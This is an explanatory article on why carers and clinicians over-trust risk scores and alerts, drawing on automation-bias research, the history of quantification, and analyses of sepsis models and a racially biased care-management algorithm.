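# Over-trust in data-backed decision tools and the opacity of machine learning in care

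## What does it mean to over-trust a decision tool in care?

People over-trust a decision tool when they rely on it more than its accuracy warrants. Decision tools are programs that give a carer or clinician a score, an alert or a recommendation about a particular person. In medicine they are usually called clinical decision support. Hospitals use them to spot infections and read scans; care homes, home-care services and child-protection agencies use them to judge who is at risk and who needs help. Many of the newer tools are machine-learning models, which derive their rules from past data, while older tools followed rules that people wrote by hand. Research on over-trust began largely in aviation, with studies of how pilots used cockpit automation.

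Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* reports an example from an emergency department in Henderson, Nevada, as told by a nurse there, Adam Hart. An elderly woman arrived by ambulance with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's computer system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The charge nurse, who was directing the other nurses, told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart examined the woman and found a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, and a large volume of fluid could have ended up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead anyway because of the alert. Hart refused, and a physician who overheard the argument changed the order. The hospital said it could not comment on a specific case.

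Several steps lie between a patient's data and an order like that one. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes them for COMPOSER, a system used in two San Diego emergency departments. Every hour, software pulls vital signs, laboratory results, age, sex, other illnesses and current medicines from each patient's electronic record. A neural network, a machine-learning model made of many layers of weighted sums, uses these to score the patient's risk of developing sepsis within the next four hours. If the data differ too much from the cases it learned from, it returns "indeterminate". The hospital's team chose a threshold low enough to catch 80% of sepsis cases. At that threshold, about 20% of alerts are correct (the tool's positive predictive value). When a nurse next opens the chart of a patient above the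 threshold, an alert shows the main factors behind the score. The nurse can record that there is no sign of infection, that treatment is already under way, or that they will notify a doctor at once. Nurses chose to notify a doctor for more than half of the alerts.

In San Diego the alert usually leads to a conversation with a doctor, while in Henderson a protocol turned it into an order for fluids. The harm a wrong alert can do depends heavily on this last step, which is not part of the model.

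### The kinds of tool

The earliest automated sepsis alerts used hand-written rules that raised an alarm when temperature, pulse and a few other readings crossed set limits. Care homes and hospital wards have long used similar tools on paper, and now use them in software. The Braden scale, for example, estimates a person's risk of pressure sores by adding up a nurse's ratings of six things, including mobility and skin moisture, and anyone can redo the sum.

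Statistical scores also add things up, but the weights come from data on past patients. The software company Epic released such a model for sepsis in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Social services use statistical scores too. Since 2016, staff who screen child-protection calls in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have seen a score from 1 to 20 for the family concerned. The second version of Epic's model, from 2022, replaced the weighted sum with a large set of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. It draws on diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nursing assessments, medicines and procedures, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026). Nobody could redo the calculation by hand at a bedside. The nurse sees much the same thing as before, a number between 0 and 100 that the system recalculates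 every 15 minutes. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that 731 hospitals were using the new version by August 2025, while more than 100 health care organisations still ran the old one.

In breast screening, computer-aided detection uses an image classifier to mark areas of a mammogram that might be cancer, and a radiologist decides whether to call the woman back for tests. The designers meant the marks only to prompt the radiologist to look at those areas, not to count as evidence for a diagnosis.

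The newest kind of decision tool is built on a large language model (LLM), a machine-learning model that produces text. Stanford Medicine's ChatEHR lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's record in plain language, and one physician credited it with finding buried information that helped a team diagnose a cancer patient. Because it answers in prose, with no threshold for a hospital to adjust, its error rate is harder to measure than that of a tool that produces a score.

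Tools also influence care after a patient leaves hospital. *Automation complacency* (Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes how a discharge-planning algorithm could clear a patient to go home and have physiotherapy there, even though the patient cannot walk on level ground and lives up several flights of stairs. The recommendation might be sound based on everything in the medical record, but the record does not include the stairs.

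### Relying, trusting and deserving trust

To understand the evidence, we need to distinguish reliance, trust and trustworthiness, which people often conflate in everyday speech. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a tool's output, whatever one thinks of the tool. Trust is an attitude, a willingness to depend on something while vulnerable to its failure. Trustworthiness is a quality of the tool, whatever makes it deserve trust, whether or not anyone trusts it.

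A clinician can easily rely on a tool without trusting it. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in Modesto, California, told Scientific American that he estimates roughly half the alerts from his hospital's central monitoring team are false. Bedside staff check every one anyway because hospital policy requires it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of experiments on people working with AI advice, note that someone may have little trust in a system and still have to use it. People can also rely on a tool they mistrust without being required to. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, found that computer-aided detection made some readers of mammograms worse on some cases, and that this could happen even among readers who said they mistrusted the tool, so a questionnaire about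 trust would not have revealed the problem.

Trust can also attach to things that don't deserve it. Starke and Ienca, in *Misplaced Trust and Distrust*, give the example of a patient who accepts a treatment recommendation from a poor system because its developers marketed it aggressively. They add a less obvious case, in which the system is good but the patient trusts it only because it is convenient. Nothing goes wrong that time. The habit, though, will carry over to the next convenient system, which may be dangerous. Distrust goes astray in the same ways: a patient may reject a well-tested tool out of prejudice against the head of the company that made it. On the other hand, a patient from an ethnic minority has good reason to doubt a diagnostic model whose makers trained it only on other populations. (Some philosophers hold that a machine is not the sort of thing one can trust at all,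 a dispute taken up later.)

### Four outcomes

Over-trust is hard to observe directly, so researchers mostly study what people do with advice. They look at whether each piece of advice was right and whether the person followed it.

| | Tool is right | Tool is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **User follows** | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
| **User rejects** | Under-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

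Under-reliance can do as much damage as over-reliance. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who rejects an accurate AI diagnosis, which could lead to a preventable death.

Before filling in the table, one has to decide whether the output in question is the estimate of risk or the instruction that follows from it. Hart's patient, for example, may well have had sepsis. If she did, the flag was right, and Hart rejected the treatment that the protocol attached to it, not the flag itself.

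Agreement causes a second difficulty. Suppose a doctor has already settled on pneumonia when the tool also suggests pneumonia, and both are wrong. The case lands in the over-reliance cell although the tool may have changed nothing. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore uses a stricter test. Participants decide first, then see the advice, then decide again, and over-reliance means abandoning a correct first answer for wrong advice. If the first answer already matched the advice, the case reveals nothing about reliance. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) builds the same restriction into a formula. The level of reliance is

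$$\gamma = \Pr[a = y^{AI} \mid y^{AI} \neq y^{H}]$$

or, in words, the probability that the person's final choice $a$ is the AI's answer $y^{AI}$, counting only cases where that answer differs from the human one, $y^{H}$.

This is cleaner, but it needs a record of what the person thought beforehand, which busy wards seldom keep. Most of the careful measurement therefore comes from laboratories, usually with participants who aren't clinicians. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices.

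### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over other evidence. Alberdi and colleagues trace the term to work by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and others on pilots in simulated flight. In a 1998 study of pilots in computerised cockpits, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues attributed the bias to people using automated cues as a shortcut instead of actively seeking and weighing information.

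The bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows an automated instruction without checking it against other evidence, or in spite of that evidence. An example would have been giving Hart's patient the fluids after seeing the catheter. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine failed to flag it, as when a radiologist misses a tumour that the detection software left unmarked. Omissions fit the four-way table only if the absence of an alert counts as advice that all is well, which is how users of alerting tools tend to read it.

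In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured both in an experiment with 80 students. They tracked a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and had to respond to 100 events. Half the students had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended actions. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong directions on another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always accurate, so it was rational to rely on the gauges. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directions.

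The students with the aid thought it was right about 81% of the time, when it was actually right 94% of the time. They over-relied on the tool even though they underrated it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that over-reliance is simply too much confidence. They also gave more correct responses than the students without the aid, 88.67 out of 100 compared with 83.68, because the aid prevented more errors than it caused.

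The lapse is often called complacency. Alberdi and colleagues object that the term implies the user is at fault. A tool that raises many false alarms can use up the time and attention a person needs for a proper search, so the person may miss things even without trusting the tool.

### How much following is too much?

Skitka's result means that how often people follow a tool cannot by itself show that they over-trust it. Suppose a tool is right in 20 of 30 yes-or-no cases, and a user follows it in 20 and rejects it in 10. If the tool was wrong in all ten cases the user rejected, all 30 decisions are correct. If it was right in all ten, only ten decisions are correct. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) uses these proportions to show that the same rate of following can result in anywhere from 33% to 100% accuracy.

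What matters is whether the user can tell good advice from bad. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with advice that was right 75% of the time, the accuracy of person and tool together is 0.75x + 0.25y, where x is the share of correct advice the person follows and y the share of wrong advice the person overrides. Someone who follows 80% of all advice, with no sense of which is which, scores 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2, or 65%. Following everything would score 75%. For a person who can't discriminate, then, occasional independence makes things worse. (In that experiment, changes to the interface altered how often people followed the advice and left their ability to discriminate where it was.)

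*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) distinguishes two ways of judging reliance on a tool. Judged by outcome, following advice that proves wrong is a failure. Judged by strategy, deferring to the tool is appropriate when it is more likely to be right than the person. A nurse can fail the first test and pass the second in the same case. The strategic test seems fairer for judging a person, but it is hard to meet because the nurse has to know how reliable the tool is and whether it tends to be wrong about patients like this one.

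Whether to respond to an alert depends on the good and harm the response could do, as well as on the alert's accuracy. Let B be the good that a response does a patient with sepsis, and C the harm it does a patient without it. If one alert in five is correct, responding to all of them does more good than harm when 0.2B exceeds 0.8C, that is, when B is more than four times C. Spending a few minutes at the bedside easily meets this condition. Giving a large infusion may meet it for most patients but fall far short for one on dialysis, whom the fluid could harm with or without sepsis.

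The San Diego figures are consistent with this reasoning. Although four in five alerts were expected to be false, 9.5% of patients with sepsis died in hospital after the launch, compared with the 11.4% Boussina and colleagues expected without the tool. However, the study compared periods before and after the launch, with no randomised control group, and the fall in deaths was significant at only one of the two hospitals. The team also did not measure harm to flagged patients who had no sepsis, so C is still unknown.

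Clinicians can be right to reject a tool's advice often, just as they can be right to follow it often. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) tested Epic's second model and found that 14.5% of the patients it flagged went on to develop sepsis. When every score was counted separately, there were about 24 false alerts for each true one, so a nurse who dismissed most of these alerts would usually have been right. How much trust a tool deserves also varies by site. Wong and colleagues found that, with the threshold set at each site to catch 60% of cases, 26% of flagged patients at Oregon Health & Science University had sepsis, compared with 13% at the University of Michigan. A nurse who moved from Oregon to Michigan and trusted the alerts as much as before would be trusting them twice as much as their accuracy there justified.

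## Why do people take a computed number for a fact?

An alert from Epic's sepsis score is about twice as likely to be right in Oregon as in Michigan, but the score looks the same on screen in both places. Staff can't tell from the screen how reliable a score is, so if they believe it, they must have some other reason. One reason, much older than computers, is that nobody in particular seems to have chosen the number. The historian Theodore Porter developed this idea in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) and stated it more briefly in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996).

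### Numbers as a defence against distrust

Porter uses "objective" to mean the opposite of "subjective", not "true". In this sense, a procedure is objective if any two competent people who follow it get the same result. Porter argues that such procedures are most needed by people whom outsiders distrust. A weaker profession has to show its calculations and follow fixed rules in making them, because it cannot ask the public to accept its judgment the way a profession with high standing can.

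Porter gives American accountants as one example. In the 1920s and 1930s, some of their leaders argued that figures alone often mislead, that accountancy is an art of interpretation, and that the public would do better to rely on professional judgment. Government regulators feared that investors would lose confidence in company accounts, so they pressed for standard categories. The accountants largely lost, and they set up their own standards board to stop the Securities and Exchange Commission from dictating everything to them. Investors today get audited figures but generally no opinion from the auditor on whether the firm is sound, even though, as Porter notes, legal accounts can be thoroughly misleading.

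Cost-benefit analysis has a similar history. A 1936 law required the US Army Corps of Engineers to find that a flood-control project's benefits exceeded its costs before building it. Members of Congress wanted projects for their districts and seldom examined the Corps's figures closely. Railways and electricity companies, which stood to lose business, sent representatives to hearings to challenge the figures. Then a rival agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, fought the Corps for more than a decade over a dam on the Kings River in California. The two agencies counted benefits differently and got contradictory results. Uniform rules seemed the only way to avoid another such fight. On Porter's account, the engineers adopted strict rules because powerful rivals had cast doubt on their judgment, not because they were naturally inclined to quantify everything.

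Medicine followed the same course. American drug regulators adopted statistical tests because the field was so contested that outsiders could not easily tell whether an official was using judgment or deciding arbitrarily. The tests also shifted power from doctors to the regulators. A risk score can have a similar effect in a hospital or a social services department, since it lets a manager or a court review a decision about someone they have never met. The charge nurse in Henderson who insisted on fluids could point to an alert and a protocol, while Hart had only his own examination of the patient.

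Porter does not think all this is a mistake. In an interview in Triple Canopy's *the greatest number*, he considers a welfare system in which a few officials award benefits according to their own judgement of who needs them. The officials might favour people close to them, and the system would be especially bad for anyone they saw as different. Fixed rules protect those people, but a rule can treat everyone alike and still be wrong about many of them.

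The rules don't get rid of judgment either. Passi and Jackson (2018), in *Trust in Data Science*, quote Porter's description of quantification as "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". The San Diego team, for example, decided how many false alerts to accept when it set the threshold, but a nurse who opens a chart sees only the alert.

### Mechanical objectivity

The historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison, who studied scientific images, call the underlying ideal mechanical objectivity. Naturalists had long published "reasoned" pictures, in which they selected a good specimen and used their judgment to bring out what was typical. During the nineteenth century many scientists came to prefer photographs and other mechanical records, because no one's judgment had shaped them. Daston, in *Objectivity and the Escape from Perspective*, writes that this ideal "forbids interpretation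 in reporting and picturing scientific results". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* explains, the ideal allowed science to grow beyond circles of people who knew and trusted one another, because scientists could trust procedures instead of individuals.

No procedure is entirely free of human decisions. Even measuring temperature, a model of objectivity, required them. Mercury, air and water thermometers agree at 0°C and 100°C, where their makers fix the scale, but disagree in between, so scientists had to find reasons to prefer one.

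Passi and Jackson studied a data science team at a large American e-commerce company, where one of the two researchers worked for six months in 2017. The staff readily acknowledged that their data and models were partial and messy, and they decided whether to trust a result by arguing about it with colleagues. The people who later use a score usually take no part in such arguments.

Porter's history explains why institutions adopt numbers better than it explains why individuals believe them. The railways and electricity companies did not take the Corps's figures for facts, because they had the experts, money and motive to challenge them. A nurse on a night shift has none of these, and it takes experiments to find out how people in that position respond to numbers.

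### Numbers gain weight in decisions

Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024) ran 21 experiments with more than 23,000 people for *Does counting change what counts?*, and published their plans before collecting the data. In one experiment, 1,000 people chose between two imaginary hotels. Hotel Milton cost $100 a night and was rated three stars, while Hotel Luxe cost $400 and was rated five. Half the participants saw the ratings as numbers and the prices as rows of cash symbols. The other half saw the prices as numbers and the ratings as rows of stars. Hotel Luxe was chosen by 51.6% of those who saw numerical ratings, but only 33.0% of those who saw numerical prices.

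People shift towards whichever option is better on the dimension shown as a number, which the researchers call quantification fixation. This effect also occurred when participants saw only one hotel and decided whether to book it, which is closer to the position of a nurse with one patient and one score.

Rows of symbols are vaguer than numbers, so participants might have discounted what they could not read exactly. To rule this out, Chang and colleagues gave people a key in some experiments, including one in which 2,000 participants chose which of two software engineers to promote. One engineer was more likely to advance through the company and the other to stay. The instructions gave a percentage for each phrase, such as 95% for "almost certain".

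| What participants saw as a number | Share who chose the engineer more likely to advance |
|---|---|
| Both likelihoods | 27.9% |
| Neither likelihood | 32.7% |
| Only the likelihood of advancing | 44.2% |
| Only the likelihood of staying | 21.8% |

The difference between the first two rows is not statistically significant. Numbers made little difference when both qualities had them. The distortion came from giving one quality as a number and describing the other in words. That mixture is common in care. Chang and colleagues mention cancer treatment, where a patient may have to weigh expected length of life, which is easily given as a number, against quality of life, which is not. The discharge algorithm in the previous section raises a similar problem, because staff will have to weigh a recovery score against a relative's description of the stairs.

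The effect can also cost people money. In another experiment, participants hired a worker and earned a bonus according to the worker's score in a trivia game. They could see each candidate's results in two other games, one of which predicted trivia scores better. Participants who saw the weaker predictor as a number and the stronger one as a bar graph earned 6% less.

Chang and colleagues attribute the extra weight people give numbers largely to ease of comparison. It is easy to see that 95% is 15 points higher than 80%, whereas comparing "almost certain" with "a very good chance" takes an extra step. If they are right, numbers that are harder to compare should have less influence. They tested this by asking 2,000 people to choose between two public parks, one with more benefit to the community and the other with more efficiency. Some saw simple scores such as 75/100 and 25/100. Others saw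 51/68 and 23/92, which are the same proportions but harder to compare. With the simple scores, 84.1% chose the high-benefit park when benefit was given as a number and 75.0% when efficiency was. With the harder scores, the figures were 72.7% and 78.4%, so giving benefit as a number no longer made people more likely to choose that park.

A rival explanation is that people take a number as a hint that the thing measured matters, since somebody chose to measure it. Chang and colleagues tested this with a choice between restaurants that differed in cost and travel time, which had already produced a strong fixation effect. They asked a new group which of the two mattered more. Among those who saw costs as numbers, 72.4% said cost, compared with 76.4% of those who saw travel times as numbers. The two figures were statistically equivalent within the margin the researchers allowed, which makes the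 hint explanation unlikely, at least for restaurants.

In a nationally representative sample of 602 American adults, scores on a numeracy test made no difference to the effect, but people who said they felt comfortable with numbers showed it more strongly. Many clinicians are presumably comfortable with numbers, though none of the main experiments tested clinicians or concerned a decision about care.

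### Do people believe numbers more?

People can give one piece of information more weight in a decision without believing it more than the rest. The hotel participants had no reason to doubt the prices or the ratings, so they could accept both completely and still let one count for more. Chang and colleagues leave open whether people also find numerical information more trustworthy.

An older experiment comes closer to measuring belief in a medical score. In *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable* (2011), Witteman, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues asked 3,422 American adults to imagine visiting a website that calculated their lifetime risk of kidney cancer. Participants answered 11 or 17 questions about real risk factors. The site then showed them a figure close to 2%, assigned at random regardless of their answers. Fewer than one in ten gave it a low rating for believability.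 But a figure near 2% was plausible for most people, since the average American's lifetime risk was about 1.5%. The experiment also had no group that received its result in words, so it can't show that people believe a number more than a phrase.

Witteman and colleagues tested whether extra decimal places make a number more convincing, and found that they made it slightly less so. Of the people whose result was a plain 2%, 52% found it highly believable, compared with 42% of those whose result had three decimal places, such as 2.133%. The researchers suggest that whole numbers may be easier to understand. When participants later compared two figures side by side, most saw no difference between them. The minority who did see one tended to call the longer figure more accurate and more scientific, but less believable.

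Precision seems to have a different effect when the estimate comes from a person. Daniel Oppenheimer and colleagues found that listeners judged someone who answered "2,611 miles" to be more confident than someone who answered "2,600 miles". InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* describes a second experiment, in which 163 people guessed the prices of goods using suggestions from an audience, then chose which audience members would advise them in later rounds. They preferred those who had suggested a price like $63 to those who had suggested $60. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* points out that a charlatan could exploit this with false precision.

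Between people the cue has some basis. Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that the more precise a person's estimate was, the more accurate it tended to be, and the more confident the person was in it. A computer program, by contrast, displays as many digits as its designer chooses. Witteman and colleagues give the example of a 55-year-old woman who looks up her ten-year risk of breast cancer on two websites. One puts it at 2.1% and the other at 5.05399%, and the extra digits are no reason to prefer the second. (The ways in which an exact-looking score can mislead are the subject of the next section.)

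Some people do discount high confidence. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that people who did poorly on a test of reflective thinking took high confidence as a sign of expertise. Those who did well tended to take it as a sign of incompetence, unless the situation seemed to justify the confidence.

### The chart that stopped persuading

A well-known 2014 study, Tal and Wansink's *Blinded with science*, seemed to show that people find a claim more believable just because it looks scientific. Participants read that a new drug had cut the share of people who caught a cold from 87% to 47%, and some also saw a bar chart of the same two figures. Ten of the 31 people who read only the text said the drug did not really reduce illness, compared with one of the 29 who also saw the chart. Another experiment in the study found a similar effect from adding a chemical formula.

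Dragicevic and Jansen (2018), in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, repeated the chart experiments four times with 623 people in all and did not find the effect again. In their first attempt, with twice the original number of participants, 90% believed in the drug without the chart and 87% with it. They also tested understanding by asking how many of 20 people who would otherwise fall ill would still do so after taking the drug. Across the four experiments, the chart helped people understand the figures a little, more than it persuaded them. The original sample was small and they could not reproduce every detail of its setting, so they allow that the effect may exist under particular conditions. They did not retest the chemical formula.

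The evidence that people believe numbers and charts merely because they look scientific is therefore weak. There is much stronger evidence that people give less weight to information in words when it appears beside a number, and this could mislead even a carer who has no special faith in the tool.

### Algorithm appreciation and algorithm aversion

People may also respond to where a number came from. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, asked participants to estimate a person's weight from a photograph, showed them a second estimate, and let them revise. Everyone saw the same second estimate. The researchers told some participants that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. They then measured how far each person moved:

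$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

A person who ignores the advice scores 0 and one who adopts it entirely scores 1. Participants averaged 0.45 when they thought the advice came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from people. Results were similar when participants forecast the popularity of songs and predicted romantic attraction.

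Four years earlier, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Algorithm Aversion*. In several of their experiments, participants forecast how well business school applicants would do, with a statistical model available for the same task. Some first watched the model make forecasts and learned how each had turned out. Everyone then chose whether to tie their bonus to the model's forecasts or a human's. Those who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human. They had also seen it make mistakes, and people lost confidence in the model faster than in a human who made the same mistakes.

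The two results are compatible. Logg and colleagues' participants never learned whether the advice was right, so they had no errors to make them trust the algorithm less. Dietvorst and colleagues showed that people lose trust in an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. The studies also used different measures. Moving part of the way towards an algorithm's estimate is a smaller concession than giving up one's own judgment, and Logg and colleagues found that appreciation weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. They also found that national security professionals gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. Findings from lay people may therefore not apply to clinicians, whose own trials are discussed later.

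Whether people prefer AI to a human also depends on the task. Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) combined the results of 163 studies in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* and concluded that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans at the task and that the task does not require attention to what is particular about the individual. If either condition fails, people tend to prefer the human. Sorting large amounts of data usually meets both conditions, while therapy and medical diagnosis often fail the second.

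Wording can shift these attitudes further. In *What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?*, Inie (2024) asked more than 450 people to choose between pairs of fictional products, including one that listened to a person's speech for signs of dementia. Participants read either a technical description or one written like enthusiastic news coverage, and the description affected some people's judgments.

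Care tools fit both sides of the distinction that Qin and colleagues draw. A sepsis score sorts through more data than a nurse could, which favours the machine, but it is also a judgment about one sick person. Whether people trust the tool may then depend on how visible its errors are. Nurses who check every alert at the bedside, as Elven Mitchell's colleagues do, keep seeing the false ones. A hospital team that sends a patient home on an algorithm's advice may never hear how the patient managed the stairs, so it has far less reason to lose confidence in the tool.

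## What can be wrong with a score that looks exact?

A risk score can mislead even when the software has calculated it correctly. Before there is anything to calculate, developers have to decide what the score should predict, which recorded measure will stand in for it, and whose records to use. A hospital or agency then decides how high a score must be before staff act on it. The screen shows none of these decisions. (Errors can also hide inside the model itself, a problem for a later section.)

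### What to predict and how to measure it

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to pick patients for care management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and extra primary care appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type scored about 200 million people a year in the United States.

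Ideally, such a programme would enrol the people it would help most. Predicting who they are is hard because it means estimating how each patient would do with and without the programme. Health systems instead assumed that the people with the greatest needs would benefit most, so they only had to predict need. Because insurance records have no entry for need, the developer used the next year's medical costs as a stand-in. This looked reasonable, since sicker people cost more on average, saving money was one of the programmes' aims, and most of the industry did the same.

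The researchers compared the scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. At that cut-off, Black patients had 26.3% more active chronic conditions than White patients, with an average of 4.8 compared with 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

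The algorithm did not use race as an input, and its cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to likely reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. People who receive less care cost less, so an accurate prediction of cost understated how ill Black patients were.

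To see how much the target mattered, the researchers trained three new models on the same patients, changing only what each one predicted. They then looked at the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Target | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
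| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The share of Black patients selected for help nearly doubles from the first row to the last, but a developer who compared only the last two columns would find the three models fairly similar.

In a separate simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation measured the size of the disparity and did not test a new target. The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When it tried a target that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

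Epic's first sepsis model also had a questionable target. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that the company identified past cases from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use inconsistently. It dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore predicted when clinicians would recognise sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers who tested the model, objects that clinicians miss sepsis. The model also used antibiotics as an input, as Wong and colleagues note, so a score could rise because a doctor had already started treatment.

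A better target for sepsis is hard to find because experts define the condition in several ways. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* applied three standard definitions to the same 198,494 hospital visits in the north-eastern United States. Sepsis was present in 2.9% of visits under the definition most common in research, 2.0% under the one for public health surveillance, and 1.2% under the one the government uses to judge hospitals.

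Developers of image classifiers often rely on experts' labels, which have a similar weakness. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) discusses software that identifies plasma cells in bone marrow. Doctors diagnose multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, partly by whether these cells make up at least 10% of the sample, yet experienced specialists disagree about borderline cells. If developers settle each disagreement by majority vote, the training data no longer show which cells were borderline. A model that scores 94% on such data matches the majority label 94% of the time, but it may be right more or less often than that.

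### Whose records, and which threshold

Epic built its first sepsis model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of hospitals then used it on their own patients. Hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses have particular reason to want a warning system, but Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse there.

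The model's performance may differ between hospitals partly because of where patients develop sepsis. Wong and colleagues found that the second version did better at hospitals where more patients already had sepsis in the emergency department. Sepsis that develops during a hospital stay tends to be more complicated and harder to predict.

Missing data can also make a score misleading. The second model gives no reliable score in the first hour unless the patient has had a complete blood count, so Wong and colleagues had to leave out patients who developed sepsis in that hour and hadn't had the test. At the University of Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. The published accuracy figures don't cover them, and a nurse who sees no alert for such a patient learns nothing about the patient's risk.

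Someone must then choose a threshold. Lowering it catches more true cases but sets off more false alarms. When the Michigan researchers published their test of the first model, Epic replied that they had picked a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to "cast a wide net", as Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports. Epic also said that the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model.

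No threshold is right for every purpose, because the choice depends on what a false alarm costs. With B as the good a response does a patient with sepsis and C as the harm it does one without, as before, staff should respond when the patient's probability of sepsis, p, satisfies

$$p > \frac{C}{B + C}$$

If a response can do as much harm as good, the threshold for acting on a score is 50%, and it falls as the harm shrinks. A hospital that uses the same threshold for a bedside check and a large infusion therefore has the wrong threshold for at least one of them. This rule works only if the score is a real probability, and many scores are not.

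### How often is an alert right?

Andrew Wong, Singh and others at Michigan published their test of Epic's first model in 2021. It covered 38,455 hospital stays, of which 2,552, or 6.6%, involved sepsis. At a threshold of 6, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays. It caught 843 of the sepsis cases and missed the other 1,709.

The model flagged 843 of the 2,552 hospital stays with sepsis, so its sensitivity, the share of people with the condition whom a tool flags, was 33%. It also raised false alerts in 6,128 of the 35,903 stays without sepsis, so its specificity, the share of people without the condition whom a tool does not flag, was 83%.

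A nurse looking at an alert needs a different figure, the positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that are correct. We can calculate it for 1,000 hospital stays with the same rates. Sepsis occurs in 66 of them, and the model flags a third of these, or 22. It also flags 17% of the 934 stays without sepsis, or 159.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | 22 | 159 | 181 |
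| **No alert** | 44 | 775 | 819 |
| **Total** | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

Of the 181 patients with an alert, 22 have sepsis, which is 12%. Staff would have to evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one case. Bayes' rule gives the same answer without the imaginary patients:

$$P(\text{sepsis} \mid \text{alert}) = \frac{0.33 \times 0.066}{0.33 \times 0.066 + 0.17 \times 0.934} \approx 0.12$$

The numerator is the probability that a patient has sepsis and sets off an alert. The denominator adds the probability that a patient does not have sepsis but sets one off. Most alerts are false because there are 14 times as many patients without sepsis as with it, so even a modest error rate among them produces many false alerts.

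The same calculation shows how much depends on how common the condition is. On a ward where 2% of patients develop sepsis, a tool with this sensitivity and specificity would be right in about 4% of its alerts. Where 20% develop it, the figure would be 33%. (In practice, sensitivity and specificity also change from place to place.)

The absence of an alert should barely have reassured anyone, because 44 of the 819 patients without one have sepsis. That is 5.4%, compared with 6.6% of all patients. The alerts also added little to what staff already knew. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183, or 7%, whom clinicians had failed to give antibiotics in time.

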